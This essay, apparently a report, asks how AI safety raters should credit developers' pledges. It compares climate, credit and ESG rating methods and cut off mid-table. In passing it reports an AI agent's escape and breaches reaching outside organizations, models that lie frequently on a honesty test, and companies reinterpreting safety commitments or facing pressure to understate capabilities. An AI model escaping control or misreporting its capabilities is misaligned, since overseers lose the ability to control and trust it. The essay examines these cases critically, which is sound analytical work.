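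The first results won't come until about 2032, when five-year targets that start in 2027 end. Companies can also keep submitting targets under the old standard until January 31, 2028. Hans (2026), in *Intent to integrity*, counted more than 2,600 net-zero targets validated under that standard. SBTi planned a separate policy, due in the last quarter of 2026, on how the new assessment would apply to companies already in its system (SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here*).

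Version 2.0 also changes the first step, which now requires only internal approval at a company's highest level. Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* explains that SBTi considered requiring companies to state a net-zero commitment or ambition publicly before validation, but dropped the idea. Without a required public statement, fewer companies should gain publicity from a commitment and never write a target, but outsiders will also learn less about companies that considered a target and gave up.

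NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) raises a different concern, that companies will have more choice over what their targets cover. Similar companies in the same industry could set targets that outsiders find hard to compare, and some might leave emissions from the use of their products out of near-term targets. SBTi describes this omission as a tightly constrained exception that needs its approval. Even so, validation will be less informative if two validated targets can cover very different things.

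### Separate scores for management and emissions

The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), which investors set up to assess how companies are preparing for a low-carbon economy, scores companies on two measures and doesn't combine them. Management Quality covers a company's policies and processes, while Carbon Performance compares its emissions with what the Paris Agreement on climate change would require. By the end of 2025, TPI had scored around 2,000 companies on Management Quality and more than 550 on Carbon Performance (TPI, 2025).

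According to *TPI's methodology report* (Jahn, Ingham and Dietz, 2023), TPI scores companies' emissions management separately from their emissions partly because research has found no clear relationship between the two. A company can manage its emissions well and still have high ones, perhaps because high emitters have the most reason to build good management systems. Investors can see this from two separate scores but not from an average.

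Management Quality has 23 yes-or-no indicators arranged in levels from 0 to 5. A company has to pass every indicator on one level before it can move up to the next, so unlike in the AI Safety Index, a strong result on one indicator can't make up for a failure on another. Three of the indicators concern whether the company has a target:

- **Level 2:** it has set a target to reduce emissions, which need not include a number.
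- **Level 3:** it has set a target with a number.
- **Level 4:** it has set a target with a number that runs for more than five years.

A single long-term target with a number satisfies all three. A company held at Level 3 only because it lacked such a target would move up to Level 4 as soon as it announced one. None of the 23 indicators measures whether the company met its previous targets, so missing one doesn't lower its level. The higher levels require more than a promise. At Level 5, for example, the company has to state how much each planned action will contribute to the target.

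Much of Carbon Performance also depends on targets, despite its name. For each company, TPI calculates emissions intensity, which is emissions divided by a measure of activity such as tonnes of steel produced. It takes recent values from what the company has reported and calculates future values by assuming that the company will meet its targets exactly. It then compares this path with benchmarks for the sector, such as one consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

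Suppose a steelmaker emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and announces that it will reach 1 tonne by 2035. TPI would immediately lower the company's projected emissions path, and the company might then meet a benchmark that it failed the day before. If it is still at 1.8 tonnes in 2035, TPI will correct the path to show that figure. But if the company then promises to reach 1 tonne by 2040, TPI will assume that it meets the new target, even though it missed the last one.

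Jahn and colleagues describe Management Quality as focusing on processes and Carbon Performance as focusing on ambition and commitment. TPI has since started to look more closely at whether companies are likely to deliver, and *State of the corporate transition 2025* (Amin, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) added an analysis of how credible companies' transition plans are. Anyone who copies TPI's two scores to rate AI developers should check what goes into each, because a score called "performance" can be based largely on promises.

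### Turning targets into a temperature

MSCI, the rating agency whose environmental scores appear in the study of expired targets, also publishes a measure called Implied Temperature Rise. It estimates how much the world would warm if the whole economy exceeded its carbon budget by the same proportion as a given company. A carbon budget is the total amount a company or economy can emit before warming passes a chosen limit.

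MSCI's *Implied Temperature Rise Methodology* (2026) sets out the calculation in four steps. MSCI first gives the company a budget up to 2050 based on its revenue, industries and regions, and each year subtracts what the company has actually emitted. It then projects the company's future emissions from its targets, with a discount for targets that lack credibility:

*Projected emissions = w × emissions if the company meets its targets + (1 − w) × baseline emissions*

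The baseline assumes that emissions grow by 1% a year. The credibility weight, w, runs from 0% for a company with no usable targets to 100% for one whose targets MSCI takes at face value. For companies outside the energy sector, it has four parts:

| Evidence | Contribution to w |
|---|---|
| A target for 2030 or earlier | 40% (20% if all targets are later) |
| Validation by SBTi | 20% |
| Past targets achieved | 20% × the share achieved |
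| On track for at least some current targets | 20% |

SBTi doesn't currently validate the targets of fossil fuel companies, so MSCI gives energy companies up to 30% for each of the last two parts.

In the third step, MSCI compares projected emissions with the remaining budget:

*Relative overshoot = (projected emissions − budget) / budget*

Finally, it turns the overshoot into a temperature. MSCI's *Implied Temperature Rise Methodology* (2021) gave a formula for this step based on a budget for 2°C. The current method starts from a scenario with 1.55°C of warming, so the equivalent is:

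*Implied temperature rise = 1.55°C + relative overshoot × remaining global budget × warming per tonne*

For the last term, MSCI cites a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

A hypothetical example shows how much credit a company gets for a promise. The company has a remaining emissions budget of 1,000 tonnes, and by 2050 it would emit 1,000 tonnes if it met its targets or 3,000 tonnes on the baseline.

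| What the company has | w | Projected emissions | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 0% | 3,000 | 200% |
| A new target for 2030 | 40% | 2,200 | 120% |
| The same, validated by SBTi | 60% | 1,800 | 80% |
| The same, and on track | 80% | 1,400 | 40% |
| The same, with all past targets achieved | 100% | 1,000 | 0% |

The announcement reduces the overshoot from 200% to 120% before the company has cut any emissions. If the remaining global budget were 500 billion tonnes, a round number for illustration, the company's implied temperature rise would fall from 2.0°C to about 1.8°C.

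Missing a target lowers the credibility weight, w, by much less than setting a new near-term target raises it. If a company had achieved four past targets and then missed a fifth, its share of targets achieved would drop from 100% to 80%, and w would drop by only 4 percentage points. In the example, the overshoot would rise from 0% to 8%. If the missed target was the company's only past one, w would fall by 20 points, still half of what a new near-term target adds. The penalty could be even smaller if nobody counts lapsed targets as missed.

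MSCI also penalizes excess emissions, even if the company never mentions the target again. If the company emits 100 tonnes more than it planned, MSCI subtracts them from its budget, as long as the company's emissions data are accurate. In the example with the missed fifth target, this would cut the budget to 900 tonnes and raise the overshoot from 8% to 20%.

The discount has a flaw that could matter for AI pledges too. The weight depends mainly on whether a company has targets and how it has done so far, and only indirectly on how hard the new target is. If the invented company had promised to emit 500 tonnes rather than 1,000, its overshoot with w at 40% would have been 100% rather than 120%. An implausibly ambitious promise can therefore get a company a better rating than a realistic one, at least until the company falls behind on all its targets. Even so, MSCI's method is a clear improvement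 on assuming that every company will keep its promises, and outsiders can use the formula to see exactly how much of a rating comes from them.

### Separate projections for policies and pledges

Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments, publishes four projections of global warming by 2100. Each gives pledges a different amount of credit, so the project doesn't have to choose a single discount. The table shows the projections from Climate Action Tracker (2025).

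| Projection | What it assumes | Warming by 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | Governments continue with current policies and action | 2.6°C | 2.1 to 3.3°C |
| 2030 and 2035 targets | They also meet their targets for those years | 2.6°C | 2.1 to 3.2°C |
| Pledges and targets | They also meet submitted and binding long-term targets | 2.2°C | 1.8 to 2.8°C |
| Optimistic | They meet everything they have announced, including net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 1.5 to 2.4°C |

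Readers can use the first figure if they trust only existing policy, or the last if they believe every promise. The 0.7°C difference is the expected improvement that depends on governments keeping their promises. The ranges overlap, but much of the uncertainty is presumably about how the climate responds to emissions, which affects all four projections alike.

A new target can change only the projections that include it. The "Policies and action" projection stays the same until a government adopts measures that would reduce emissions. If the government misses a target, this projection needs no correction because it never included the target. The projections based on pledges will have been too optimistic, and readers can see by how much.

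A new target doesn't automatically improve even the projections that count targets. If a government's target for 2030 or 2035 is weaker than what its policies would achieve anyway, Climate Action Tracker uses the policy projection instead. In November 2025, the second projection was 2.6°C, the same as the year before, despite the new targets governments had submitted for 2035.

The policy projection fell from 2.7°C to 2.6°C in the same update, but Climate Action Tracker's *little change in warming outlook now for four years* attributed this largely to a change in method. A reader who saw only the two figures could have mistaken the drop for progress by governments. AI raters should publish the same kind of explanation when a grade changes because they added an indicator or a new set of tests.

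Four figures are harder to put in a headline than one, and a buyer choosing a supplier still has to decide which figure to use. The projections also don't estimate how likely governments are to keep their promises. That is a limitation, but it avoids hiding a judgement about credibility in a single number.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

All four designs rely on an agreed unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other greenhouse gases. With this shared unit, MSCI can subtract a company's emissions from its budget, TPI can compare two steelmakers, and anyone can compare a target with the result.

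AI safety is measured in many units, with no accepted way to convert between them. OpenAI's target for alerts is in minutes, and Gray Swan reports the percentage of attacks that succeed. A rater can track each of these, but nobody knows how many minutes of faster alerts would make up for a one-point rise in successful attacks. Different kinds of incident can't be added together either. A rater can therefore discount a single measurable pledge as MSCI does, but has no equivalent of the temperature that MSCI calculates at the end.

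Emissions can be hard to measure and assign. One company's direct emissions can also count as another's scope 3 emissions, which cover its suppliers and customers, and MSCI uses its own estimates for all scope 3 figures because companies report them so inconsistently. But everyone agrees that emissions matter, while AI raters still disagree about what quantity to measure.

Companies also emit continuously, so one that has promised to halve its emissions in ten years can show after five whether it is on course. Some AI pledges can be checked in the same way. For example, a company that has promised to monitor all its agents can report the share it monitors now. But a conditional promise, such as one to pause at a danger threshold, has no partial progress to measure.

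Safety ratings also lack a baseline for how dangerous an AI developer's models will become if it makes no pledges. MSCI assumes that a company without climate targets will increase its emissions by 1% a year, which may be wrong for a particular company but is seldom unreasonable. A company that meets a target for absolute emissions has emitted less, but an AI developer could keep every promise and still pose a greater risk next year than it does now, because the danger also depends on what its models can do.

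The share of pledges these companies kept, whether 61% or 88%, is also not a reliable guide to what AI developers will do. The companies' emissions targets were fairly modest, with an average cut of about 24%, and they had years to reach them. They also had higher market values and better environmental records than other companies that reported to CDP. AI developers' pledges range from publishing a document to halting their most valuable project, and there are far fewer developers to study.

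SBTi's practice of labelling expired commitments is easier to adopt, because it doesn't require a common unit. A rater would only have to set a deadline for each pledge and keep the pledge listed after the deadline passed. The time allowed would have to be much shorter than 24 months, though, since AI developers can replace their main models several times in that period.

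## How credit and ESG ratings treat promises and past failures

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, usually a letter grade such as BB-, of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. It covers less than a climate or AI safety rating, and the agency can eventually compare its grades with actual defaults. ESG ratings, which cover a company's environmental, social and governance risks, are more like AI safety ratings because they combine many things in one score.

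### How a credit agency uses a company's plans

S&P Global Ratings, one of the largest credit rating agencies, starts by assessing a company's business risk and its financial risk, which depends mainly on debt and cash flow. It combines the two into a provisional grade called the anchor. Analysts can then adjust the anchor for other factors, including financial policy, liquidity, and management and governance. Finally, they compare the company with similar ones.

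S&P Global Ratings scores management and governance on a four-point scale. Good management can improve a company's grade, but the company's business and debts determine where the grade starts. In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, governance is one of six equal domains.

A company's plans affect its rating largely through the agency's forecast. For example, the French catering company Elior aimed to reduce its debt to 3 times its yearly earnings by the end of its 2026 financial year. In January 2026, S&P Global Ratings (2026) forecast a ratio of 4.5 for the same date, falling to 3.8 a year later. Elior and S&P define the ratio differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much S&P doubted the plan, but S&P clearly didn't just copy Elior's target into its forecast.

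The agency also considered Elior's plan to resume dividends, which would leave less money for repaying debt, and concluded that debt would still fall relative to earnings. A safety rater could likewise consider all of a developer's plans, including a larger training run or a wider release, not only the ones the developer presents as safety measures.

Once a company reports its results, a rating agency can compare them with its own forecast. S&P Global Ratings' *Tear Sheet* (2026) on Altrad, an industrial services and equipment company, reported revenue of €5.9 billion, slightly above the €5.8 billion the agency had expected. The agency's measure of earnings also took account of €66 million in exceptional costs. A safety rater will face a similar choice about whether to count an incident that a developer describes as a one-off.

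S&P Global Ratings (2017) is more cautious about the distant future. It said that ESG factors beyond its forecast period could still affect a rating if it had "a high degree of visibility and certainty" about them. Few AI pledges would pass this test, since even developers don't know what their models will be able to do in three years.

An agency can also attach an outlook to a rating to show which way the rating might move, or put the rating on watch when a particular event could change it. Neither changes the grade. According to Telenet's *Net leverage ratio* page, S&P and Fitch both rated the Belgian telecoms company BB- in 2026, but S&P's outlook was stable while Fitch's was negative.

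In August 2026, an outlook would have let a rater record OpenAI's new safety plan as a reason for a possible upgrade without raising the grade before there were results. The Hugging Face breach had already happened, so it should have affected the grade itself if it changed the rater's view of the company. Recording both in the outlook would have let the plan obscure the breach.

### What borrowers projected and what happened

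S&P has good reason not to rely on companies' own projections. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Leveraged Finance Handbook* (2024) compares what 209 companies projected when they borrowed for a merger, acquisition or buyout with what happened over the next two years. The deals date from 2015 to 2020, and all the companies had speculative-grade ratings, which means a relatively high risk of default.

The study defines leverage as debt divided by EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). A company with debt of €440 million and EBITDA of €100 million has leverage of 4.4.

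| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that earned less than projected | 95% | 84% |
| Median shortfall in earnings | 34% | 35% |
| Companies with more debt than projected | 60% | 73% |
| Median excess debt | 2% | 13% |
| Median projected leverage | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Median actual leverage | 6.7 | 6.4 |

Most of the error in projected leverage came from overestimating earnings. If the company with projected leverage of 4.4 had 2% more debt than planned, its leverage would be only 4.5. If it also earned 34% less than planned, its leverage would be 6.8, close to the actual median.

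The pandemic can't explain these results. For the 104 deals made from 2015 to 2017, both years of results came in before 2020, and only five of those companies met their earnings projection in the first year. The 27 companies with 2020 deals did somewhat better on earnings, with a median shortfall of 28% in both years, but by the second year 26 of them had more debt than they had projected.

Part of the shortfall comes from addbacks, which are adjustments that raise projected earnings by excluding costs a company considers unusual or counting savings it expects to make. In a larger sample of deals, addbacks made up about 29% of projected earnings on average. The analysts compared the adjusted projections with the earnings companies later reported. The median shortfall is about what one would expect if few addbacks turned into real earnings, although the analysts couldn't trace individual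 items, and disappointing growth or operating problems also contributed.

Large addbacks were a warning sign. As a share of projected earnings, they were about twice as large at companies whose leverage ended up more than five turns above projection (a turn is debt equal to one year's earnings) as at companies that missed by less than one turn. Companies rated in the B category also missed their leverage projections by more than those in the stronger BB category. Weaker borrowers have more need to make a deal look attractive, but their earnings are probably also harder to predict.

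The debt figures are closer to a test of promises, because companies decide what to do with spare cash. Nearly all told lenders they would use it to pay down debt, but S&P Global Ratings found they seldom did so as planned. Some must have had little cash to spare after earning much less than they had projected.

The median excess of 2% in the first year makes the promises look more reliable than they were. Suppose a company with debt of €500 million promises to reduce it to €475 million but reduces it only to €485 million. Its debt is about 2% higher than promised, but it has repaid only 60% of what it promised. A safety rater should also measure delivery against the change a company promised. If a developer monitors 90% of its agents' activity, promises 100% and reaches 92%, it has delivered a fifth of the promised improvement.

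The study's February 2026 edition had similar results. According to the lawyer John Koeppel (2026), in *EBITDA Addbacks in M&A*, only 8% of companies earned more than they had projected in the first year after a deal, and addbacks still made up 29% of adjusted earnings.

These failure rates don't apply to AI developers. The companies in the study were risky borrowers raising money for large deals, so they had a strong incentive to be optimistic. S&P keeps their names confidential, so outsiders can't check the figures. S&P also has an interest in showing that investors need independent forecasts, and the study tests the borrowers' projections rather than S&P's own.

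### Giving partial credit

Most borrowers miss their projections, but S&P Global Ratings still gives some weight to a company's plans. It rarely counts all the savings that managers expect from a merger, and the amount it does count depends partly on where the savings come from and whether the company or its owner has achieved similar ones before.

For instance, managers can cut overlapping head-office jobs themselves, but they can get cheaper supplies only if their suppliers agree. The agency also includes the upfront cost of making the savings, such as severance pay.

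The same distinction applies to AI pledges. OpenAI could widen its monitoring on its own, and reported doing so within three months. Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the whole industry depends on rival companies and governments, so a rater should give it less credit even if he is sincere. A developer's record on similar pledges is also more informative than its record on all pledges, because publishing a document on time is weak evidence that a company will stop a profitable project.

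Bloomberg's *AI Future Savings Is Latest Ebitda Tweak to Jolt Debt Investors* reported in September 2026 that Emeria, a struggling French property services company, had counted expected savings as past earnings. The company had added €20 million to its earnings for the previous twelve months, based on its estimate of what it would save over the next two years by using AI agents. At least ten investors, lawyers and analysts said they hadn't seen such an adjustment before.

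Benjamin Sabahi, head of credit research at Spread Research, said that a company should count such savings only once it has made them. Emeria replied that it had identified specific tasks to automate, that its lenders had agreed to the method and that the €20 million was only a fraction of the possible savings. Some investors thought Emeria's approach was reasonable and compared it to counting expected savings from job cuts.

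Emeria's detailed plan may well justify forecasting higher earnings next year, but it can't change what the company earned last year. A safety rater who scores a promise to monitor every agent as if the monitoring were already in place is treating a forecast as a record. The rater can avoid this mistake by listing forecasts and current practice in separate columns.

An independent forecast can also be wrong. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* covers six companies that are spending heavily on data centers, including Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. The agency generally assumes that around 2028 their revenue will grow faster and their spending will grow more slowly. Because it states this assumption openly, investors who expect the AI boom to end badly can adjust for it. A safety rater who expects a developer to keep its pledges should state that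 assumption as clearly.

### Promises written into loans

Lenders can also make a borrower's promise binding by writing it into the loan agreement as a covenant. A common covenant requires the borrower to keep leverage below a set limit. If the borrower breaks it, the lenders gain rights such as the right to demand early repayment.

A company can avoid breaking a covenant simply because the covenant doesn't apply. Telenet's leverage limit of 6.0 takes effect only if the company draws at least 40% of its revolving credit, which it can borrow as needed. On June 30, 2026, it had drawn none, so the limit didn't apply. Telenet's leverage was well below 6.0 anyway, but a company in much worse shape could also say truthfully that it hadn't broken such a covenant. Likewise, an AI developer that has promised to pause at a danger threshold, and says it hasn't reached one, can say it hasn't broken its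 promise.

Whether a borrower complies with a loan's debt limit can also depend on how the loan defines earnings. Suppose a company has debt of €600 million and earnings of €100 million, and its loan limits debt to 5 times earnings. Its debt is 6 times earnings, which breaks the limit. If the loan lets the company add €40 million of expected savings to its earnings, the ratio falls to 4.3 and it complies. S&P Global Ratings warns that broad definitions often give borrowers more room to take on debt or pay dividends. Most AI developers have similar leeway because they write their own danger thresholds and run many of the tests used to decide whether a model has reached them.

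Many recent loans have few covenants of this kind. S&P found that lenders generally recovered meaningfully less from these "covenant-lite" loans after a default than from standard ones. One reason is that a company's finances can get worse for longer before it has to negotiate. Other differences between the borrowers may explain part of the gap, but the gap is some evidence that early, enforceable checks limit the damage. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be an auditor with the power to stop a training run.

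Sustainability-linked bonds apply a similar idea to environmental or social targets. The borrower chooses a target, such as a cut in emissions, and usually pays a higher interest rate if it misses. Suppose a company borrows €500 million and agrees to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest for the last two years if it misses its target. The penalty would be €2.5 million. If meeting the target would cost €20 million, the penalty alone gives the company little reason to meet it, although it may have other reasons, such as its reputation. A rater therefore has to compare the penalty for breaking a pledge with the cost of keeping it.

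### When a borrower has already failed

A borrower's past failures can be strong evidence that it will fail again. S&P Global Ratings studied 24 struggling companies that had reorganized their loans outside the courts since mid-2017, often at the expense of lenders who didn't take part. Eleven later filed for bankruptcy. Of the other 13, all but two had defaulted again or were rated CCC+ or lower, which means the agency considers an eventual default more likely than not.

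These companies were already in trouble, so the reorganizations didn't necessarily cause the later defaults. S&P's explanation is that the reorganizations generally failed to fix the companies' underlying debt problems. For an AI rater, the equivalent question after an incident is whether the developer has fixed the cause. California alleges that OpenAI was still slow to stop a run after an agent's escape in September. If that is true, it is a better reason to keep counting the July breach than how recent the breach was.

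S&P's recovery ratings, which estimate how much lenders would get back after a default, don't account for these reorganizations until they happen, because S&P considers them too hard to predict for any particular company. S&P does warn investors that actual recoveries are likely to be lower and more volatile than its estimates. An AI rater could likewise leave unprecedented catastrophes out of a score based on incidents, but state clearly that this makes the score too optimistic.

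S&P also limits how much a company's present condition can raise the recovery rating on its debt. Unsecured debt of a company in the BB category can get a recovery rating of at most 3, which corresponds to recovering 50% to 70%. This cap reduces the need for sharp downgrades if the company's debts later change in ways that hurt unsecured lenders. S&P says the cap also appears to bring its estimates closer to actual recoveries. Raters of AI developers could use a cap for a similar reason, since a developer with a good record may soon have a much more dangerous model.

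### How ESG ratings combine risk and management

Sustainalytics, an ESG rating agency, estimates how much risk a company leaves unmanaged. For each important issue, it considers how much risk is inherent in the company's business, which ESG raters call "exposure", and how well the company manages that risk. It then adds up the unmanaged risk from all the issues. This meaning of "exposure" is different from the amount of use over which a rater counts incidents.

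A simplified version of the calculation for two invented AI developers shows why inherent risk matters:

| | Inherent risk | Share managed | Unmanaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a very capable model | 80 | 60% | 32 |
| Developer with a weaker model | 20 | 10% | 18 |

The first developer manages its risk much better than the second but still has more unmanaged risk. The AI Safety Index mostly grades management, so it would probably give the first developer the higher grade. But a regulator trying to prevent the most harm should pay more attention to that developer.

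Nobody can measure the inherent risk of an AI model precisely enough to take these numbers literally. A rater could still use rough levels, such as whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold in its developer's framework. But this would give developers another reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed one, so the rater would also want outside tests.

A more basic limitation of Sustainalytics' method for AI safety is that it focuses on the issues that pose the greatest risk to a company's economic value. An incident that badly harmed outsiders but cost the developer little might hardly affect the developer's score. An AI safety rating should count harm to everyone, whether or not the developer pays for it.

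MSCI's *ESG Ratings Process* (2022) lists 150 metrics for companies' policies and programs and 20 for their performance, alongside more than 100 governance metrics. These counts don't show how much weight each group gets. But companies publish many more policies than results, so a rater who bases scores on whatever evidence is available will tend to reward written policies. The AI Safety Index has a similar, though smaller, imbalance.

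MSCI rates companies relative to others in their industry, which helps investors who want the best company in each industry. Rating AI developers this way could be misleading. When four leading developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, a purely relative rating might not have changed, because all four had moved in the same direction.

The two agencies could therefore disagree about a company even if they had identical evidence. MSCI might rate a well-managed oil company highly relative to other oil companies, while Sustainalytics might still find that it has a lot of unmanaged risk. Neither agency would be mistaken, because they measure different things, and an average of their ratings would measure neither.

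### How controversies lower a score and fade

ESG raters call incidents and accusations of misconduct "controversies". MSCI deducts for them in its main rating and also scores them separately. In the separate score, a company's overall result is the score of its worst case (MSCI, 2023), so a long list of minor cases or good results elsewhere can't offset a severe one.

This rule would solve the problem of duplicate entries in AI incident databases, because counting a case twice can't lower a score that depends only on the worst case. But further cases no worse than the first don't lower the score either, so the rule gives a developer with one severe breach no reason to prevent a second that is no worse.

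Sustainalytics handles duplicates by combining incidents on the same topic into one event, according to its *Information Center for Issuers*. It uses some of these events in its main risk rating. It also gives each company a controversy rating, which an older version of the guide put on a scale from 0 to 5. Grouping incidents this way would suit Anthropic's three breaches, since they had a common cause. But the rater should still record how many organizations the models reached, or a developer could affect dozens of victims and have only one event on its record.

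Under its *ESG Research Controversies Methodology*, MSCI considers extenuating circumstances, whether the company's role was direct or indirect, and whether the case is still active before scoring it. These are among the questions that make AI incidents hard to judge, and a rater of AI developers could use similar categories to distinguish OpenAI's breach from those in Irregular's test environments.

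The distinction between active and inactive cases lets a rater give old incidents less weight. Time alone is a poor reason to reclassify an AI incident as inactive, because the staff and monitoring that failed may still be in place. In a rating meant to predict harm, it makes more sense to keep a case active until someone outside the company has checked the fix and newer models have gone through comparable tests without repeating the failure.

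In its main rating, MSCI deducts points for significant incidents when it assesses how well a company manages its risks, according to the sustainability website Reccessary. For business ethics, MSCI (2025) includes a key for these deductions in its published method, while the AI Safety Index has no such key. A published key lets a company see in advance how much a scandal would lower its score, and makes it harder for the rater to go easier on a company it likes.

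A deduction can still have little effect on the overall rating, because the rating averages scores across issues. Suppose a company scores 8 out of 10 on an issue that makes up a tenth of its rating. Deducting 4 points for a scandal halves the issue score but lowers the overall score by only 0.4. MSCI's separate controversy score partly makes up for this if readers look at both the rating and the controversy score.

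### What the EU requires ESG raters to disclose

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) on ESG ratings, which applies from July 2, 2026, requires raters to explain their methods publicly, including whether the analysis is "backward-looking or forward-looking" and what time horizon it covers. The regulation doesn't prescribe how much weight to give either kind of analysis.

Raters also have to state what each rating is for, including whether it assesses risks to the company, the company's impact on the world, or both. If a rating covers both, the rater has to give the proportion of each. Raters don't have to state how much of a rating is forward-looking. A rater could apparently say that its analysis considers both the past and the future without disclosing whether promises account for 5% of the rating or 50%.

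The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has limited power to close this gap. Its *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025) contains draft rules that specify the disclosures in more detail. But Arendt's *Regulation on ESG rating providers*, a law firm's guide to the regulation, notes that these rules can't add public disclosures beyond those the regulation lists. Users of a rating and many of the companies it covers get more detail, including the main indicators and how the rater weights them, so some could work out the proportion themselves.

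Raters also explain when a rating changes because of a new method. When major new information could affect a rating, the rater has to explain how it considered the information and whether the rating changed as a result. Under a similar rule, the Future of Life Institute would have had to say whether the Hugging Face breach changed OpenAI's C grade, even if it wasn't ready to publish a new edition of the index.

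AI safety raters could adopt these practices without a new law. They could also go further than the EU and publish how much of each grade depends on pledges, on current practices and on results. The European Commission has until January 2, 2029 to evaluate the regulation, including whether it has made ESG ratings more reliable.

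## Whether a pledge should raise a rating before there are results

A rater can give credit for a pledge when a company announces it, wait until the company has delivered, or give partial credit at once, with the amount depending on what the company would lose by breaking the pledge. There are serious arguments for each option.

### Credit at announcement

A rating meant to predict harm has to look forward, and past incidents are little help in predicting the worst harms. Stelling and colleagues add that AI developers may not get the chance that airlines and nuclear operators had to learn from accidents, because some harms could be irreversible or global and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. A rater who insists on results could in some cases get them only after a catastrophe.

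A public pledge also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. Because xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outsiders could see that the final version of August 2025 left them out. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

Pledges can influence other companies too. Once one developer commits to outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to claim that such a commitment is impractical. If rating credit encourages companies to make pledges, it produces these benefits before there are any results.

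All this shows that pledges are useful, but not that companies will keep them. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that they will, and they warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

### No credit before results

One reason to wait for results before raising a rating is that promises are easy to make. Gallagher presents some of the best evidence for this view in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, though she isn't writing about ratings. Her organization, The Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. She quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing providers who pay for training runs won't tolerate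 commitments that reduce their returns.

Three of Gallagher's cases involve pledges that were still in force:

- **xAI:** its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said that the limit didn't apply to coding models.
- **OpenAI:** in February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cyber capabilities. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz (the newsletter writer thezvi), concluded that the wording was clear.
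- **Google:** its framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. An updated Gemini mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then said that it had done more.

In each case, the company had an interpretation of its pledge by which it had done nothing wrong. A rater who had already given credit for the pledge would have to work out which interpretation the credit was for.

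Pledges can also distort other evidence. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its pledge to pause. According to Gallagher, he said the pledge created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a rater who rewards demanding conditional pledges may be giving companies a reason to underestimate what their models can do.

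Finally, giving credit for announcements rewards companies that are good at making them. On November 18, 2026, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that the signatories included Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts. The statement is campaign material, timed for the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, but a rater who waits for results can't be used to win confidence in the way it describes.

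Some pledges never produce results. A promise to pause at a danger threshold may not be tested for years, and until then a rater who waits for results would treat a company that has committed to pause the same as one with no plan.

### Partial credit

A rater can avoid both problems by giving a pledge some credit at once, and more if breaking it would hurt the developer and outsiders would notice. MSCI discounts climate targets according to their credibility, and S&P counts only some of the savings that borrowers promise. None of the AI raters described earlier publishes a comparable discount. The argument for such a discount comes from two classic economics papers.

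In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what economists call cheap talk. One party knows something and sends a message, and the other decides what to do. Sending the message has no direct effect on either party's payoff. Crawford and Sobel showed that the message can still be informative, but less so as the two parties' interests diverge.

In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the number is how safe a developer is. The rater wants to give a grade equal to that number, while the developer wants a grade higher by some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the developer can credibly tell the rater only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The rater then gives a grade of 0.65 or 0.15, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like a grade of 0.4, which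 is equally far from both, so developers above 0.3 prefer the high grade and those below it prefer the low one. Any finer claim would tempt developers to exaggerate. If the developer wants a grade higher by 0.25 or more, nothing it says is credible.

Most AI developers presumably want the highest grade they can get, regardless of how safe they are. If making or breaking a pledge has no consequences for the developer, the rater should therefore learn nothing from the pledge, however detailed it is.

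Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a costly action can convey information that words can't. In his example, employers can't tell which workers produce 2 units and which produce 1. An education level of *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones half as much. If employers pay 2 to anyone with an education level of 1.5 and 1 to everyone else, the more productive workers get the education, because they spend 0.75 to gain 1. The others would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't. Employers can then identify the more productive workers by their education, even though it teaches nothing in this example.

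A pledge is a useful signal of safety when it is harder for a careless company to make than for a careful one. Anthropic's plan to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation is expensive, but a careless company with as much money could spend it just as easily. Letting the evaluators read internal logs is a better signal, because a careless company has more to fear from what they would find.

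### When a company gains by pledging

A penalty for broken pledges creates the kind of difference in cost that Spence described. Suppose that a pledge earns a company *a* points when it is announced and that missing it later costs *m* points. If the company's chance of delivering is *p*, it expects to lose (1 − *p*)*m*. A company that cares only about its rating will make the pledge when

*a* > (1 − *p*)*m*

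The table shows what happens under different rules. The last column assumes that companies' chances of delivering are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Credit (*a*) | Penalty (*m*) | Who pledges | Average chance of delivery among those who pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
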